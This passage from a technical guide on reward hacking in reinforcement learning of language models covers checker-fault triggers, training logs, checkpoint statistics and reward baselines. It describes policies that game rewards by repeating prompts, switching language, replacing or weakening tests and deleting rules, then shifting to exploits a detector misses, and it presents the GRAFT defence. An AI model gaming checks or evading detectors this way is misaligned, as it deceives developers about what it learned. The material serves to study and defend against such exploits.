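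The researchers define the conditional advantage of a trigger to predict which outcome a fault will cause. They compute advantages with the exact checker, then average them over the responses that contain the trigger. Suppose half of a group is right, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If four responses contain the trigger and one of them is right, the conditional advantage is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. The trigger appears mostly in wrong answers, so rewarding it makes wrong answers more common.

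They then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one run for each. Four examples show why frequency matters too.

| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

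The policy rewarded for "reason step by" learned to repeat the prompt, which contains the phrase. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and the policy learned to answer correctly without it.

The overall error rate before training predicts little of this. When the researchers halved the range of accepted answers by keeping only one side of the reference, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up worse. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began near 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then to do the arithmetic. J would have been very low at the start of that run and very high at the start of some runs that collapsed.

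These are artificial faults on one arithmetic task, although three repeat runs and a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern. A fault does harm only if the policy finds its trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word did not harm it. A trigger that worked only half the time did little damage to the base models. Natural errors can be harmless for similar reasons, as with the leaky test suites that Zhang studied.

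Before training, a developer can group the false positives from the labelled sample by shared features, such as a phrase, a format or an unusual length. The most urgent flaws to fix in the reward function are those involving features that are already common and appear mostly in wrong answers. This search will miss exploits that the untrained policy never produces, so it can't replace monitoring during training.

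### What to record during training

The log should contain the mean and standard deviation of every component, the average response length and the share of responses that the code couldn't score. It should also include a held-out measure, since the search agent's reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell.

The false-positive rate needs to be measured again as the policy improves. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker that allowed approximate answers accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50. In Huang's mathematics experiment, the policy did not exploit the judge until about step 450. Checking every 50 steps early in the run would catch most of the exploits described here, and 50 newly labelled responses would be enough to detect a large change in the rate.

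An exact but resource-intensive checker can also supply some of the rewards. In the arithmetic experiment, using one on every tenth step mostly fixed the milder faults. Fixing the "python" fault required using it on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

People should read a random sample of responses as well as the highest-scoring ones. If an exploit appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Automated detectors help less with subtle cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model detector whose F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten agent runs at once, but the score stayed at or below 0.4 for exploits that depended on the meaning of the code.

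### Why 36 questions cannot rank checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from one point in training. Developers often score several on held-out questions and keep the best. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 30% accuracy, the standard error is 7.6 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.0 points with 500. The next table shows how this affects two common decisions, assuming the scores are independent.

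| Test size | Chance that a 30% checkpoint beats a 35% one | Expected top score among ten checkpoints that are all at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 36 questions | about 28% | about 42% |
| 500 questions | about 4% | about 33% |

Choosing the best of ten identical checkpoints on a 36-question test produces an apparent gain of 12 points. Verma ran into this problem when a ranking based on 36 questions changed after the test grew to 500.

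Testing every checkpoint on the same questions helps, because only the questions on which two checkpoints differ affect the comparison. But a 36-question test has few such questions. Suppose two checkpoints differ on ten questions, and one gets seven of them right while the other gets the remaining three. The gap is 11 points, but if the checkpoints were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven 34% of the time.

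The same arithmetic can be used as a stopping rule. The function below signals a pause in training when the last two held-out scores are clearly below the best one and the training reward is at least as high as it was at the best score.

```python
from math import sqrt

def should_pause(accuracies, rewards, n):
    best = max(range(len(accuracies)), key=accuracies.__getitem__)
    top = accuracies[best]

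    def clearly_lower(a):
        error = sqrt((a * (1 - a) + top * (1 - top)) / n)
        return top - a > 2 * error

    return (len(accuracies) > 2 and rewards[-1] >= rewards[best]
            and all(clearly_lower(a) for a in accuracies[-2:]))
```

With 500 questions and a best score of 40%, the rule takes effect after two scores below 34%. With 36 questions, it takes effect only after two scores below about 19%, and the policy may be ruined by then.

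A pause is better than an automatic stop because some runs recover. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, the Qwen policy's accuracy fell for about 100 steps and then rose again, but stayed below normal. The developer can read recent responses and decide whether to continue, repair the reward or return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Random rewards and format-only rewards

A real improvement on held-out questions may have little to do with the reward. A random reward is a useful baseline because it is independent of the response, so its J is 0 and the average advantage it gives any response is also 0. Training on it shouldn't improve a policy, but some policies improve anyway.

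Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward baseline, a developer would credit the checker with all 29.1 points, although it added only 7.7 over random rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse on random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Gupta and Joshi summarise the dispute over these results.

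Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- The limit on how far an update can move probabilities may favour responses that the model already prefers. For Qwen2.5-Math, these often contain code-like reasoning, which tends to be accurate.
- The model may have seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
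- Stronger models may gain more from any training of this kind. Supporters of this view calculate that the effect of the update limit is too small, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination inflated the MATH-500 results. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This is strong evidence for contamination, but it doesn't explain the gains on other model families, so the dispute remains open.

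A format-only reward scores whether a response has the required form, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Training with one shows how much of an improvement comes from learning to present answers in a way that the checker can read. Lv and colleagues tried a similar reward, for phrases such as "first, I need to". Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.2% on MATH-500 without any check of its answers. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%, so about 65 of the 71 points gained didn't require a correctness check. Training with the phrase reward later failed because the policy kept reconsidering its answer until it ran out of space.

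Each of these baselines requires a full training run, though a developer can use a smaller model or fewer steps. They are most useful when the policy is a Qwen model and the benchmark is older than the model. Adding a second model family and a recent benchmark makes the comparison more convincing.

### Adding a penalty for each exploit

Once a developer finds an exploit, the obvious response is to detect it and subtract points. Tarek and Beheshti tried this on medical questions with

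R = 1.0 · answer − 0.5 · leak − 0.3 · structure

The answer component is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula doesn't define a score for a right answer in the wrong format, a gap that a unit test would have revealed. The leak penalty uses the embedding comparison described earlier, and the structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning tag.

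The table compares training without and with the penalties. A violation is a response that triggers either detector.

| Model and test questions | Accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same source as training | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, different source | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, same source | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, different source | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |

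The penalties clearly reduced Qwen's violations, but Llama's increased on questions from a different source. The changes in accuracy are too small to interpret with 200 test questions per set. In a separate check of the detectors, the total violation rate fell from 13% to 2%. Leaks had affected at most 1% of responses even without the penalties, so the simple word count accounted for nearly all of the drop.

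The larger problem is that the same detectors determined the penalty and measured the violation rate. If the policy had learned to leak answers in words the detector didn't recognise, the violation rate would still have fallen. The human evaluation doesn't show whether this happened, because it compared the penalised Llama model with the untrained one. The paper reports that people chose the penalised model's response more than five times as often, with a chi-square statistic of 13.36, but that ratio among 150 judgements would give a statistic of at least 27.

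In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how penalizing detected cheating can move the policy to an exploit the detector misses. They trained Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers into a target value. The policy returned its solution and the test for it, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule against reusing numbers, or changing the problem. A detector caught every replaced test but none of the other tricks.

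The policy replaced the test in most responses when there was no penalty. Adding a penalty eliminated these replacements, but the policy deleted the rule in about 26% of responses, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The detector would have reported no cheating, although a random sample of ten responses had a 95% chance of including at least one in which the policy had deleted the rule.

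Repairing the detector after each discovery has a similar limit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers retrained a judge on the strings that had fooled it. The retraining cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found strings that fooled the repaired judge 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Keeping the exploit in removable parameters

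Ward and colleagues propose an alternative called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It uses the detector to decide which parameters to update from a rollout and leaves the reward unchanged.

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer. One set is for wanted behaviour and the other for unwanted behaviour.
2. The policy writes its rollouts with both sets switched on, and the reward function scores them as usual.
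3. If the detector flags a rollout, the update changes only the set for unwanted behaviour, at double strength. Otherwise, it changes both sets.
4. Some updates use a separate task with no known exploits. Only the set for wanted behaviour is on during these updates, so that it learns to work alone.
5. After training, the developer deletes the set for unwanted behaviour.

On the number task, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of responses before the deletion and almost never cheated afterwards. It solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model when cheating was impossible. When the updates had not been routed, deleting one set of neurons left cheating at about 22%, so the routing was necessary.

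The other two tricks never became common during this training. A likely reason is that replacing the test already earned the full reward, so learning another trick couldn't increase it. Penalizing test replacement removes that easy exploit, but the policy can then gain reward by learning a different one.

This explanation doesn't cover some of the paper's six small tasks, where the policy used undetected exploits throughout training. Deleting the neurons still removed most of those exploits. The researchers suggest that the set of neurons for unwanted behaviour had learned cheating in general, but they call their evidence weak.

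GRAFT also has drawbacks. It often performed worse than a penalty on the real task. If the policy only cheats during training, it never produces good responses to learn from. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, so the final deletion can also remove useful skills. Leaving out the updates in step 4 made no significant difference on the number task. For the six small tasks, those updates used the same task with a penalty on flagged rollouts, and leaving them out reduced performance to near zero on two of them.

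The choice of tasks also favoured GRAFT, because the researchers picked ones on which penalties were known to fail. Their detectors followed simple rules, and the reinforcement learning experiments used single responses and models of up to 8 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate agents' coding work never cheated, even when told to, but the researchers ran each method only once. When not told to cheat, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT was not clearly better than the others.

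Most developers should first try to close the loophole itself, for example by keeping the tests where the policy can't edit them. A penalty is reasonable when the detector covers the whole exploit, as a check for changed files can. GRAFT is worth trying when the detector is known to miss related exploits and the developer can modify the training code. Ward and colleagues note that one run can use both, with some detectors supplying penalties and others routing updates. With either method, developers should keep at least one detector out of training so that it can serve as a held-out measure.
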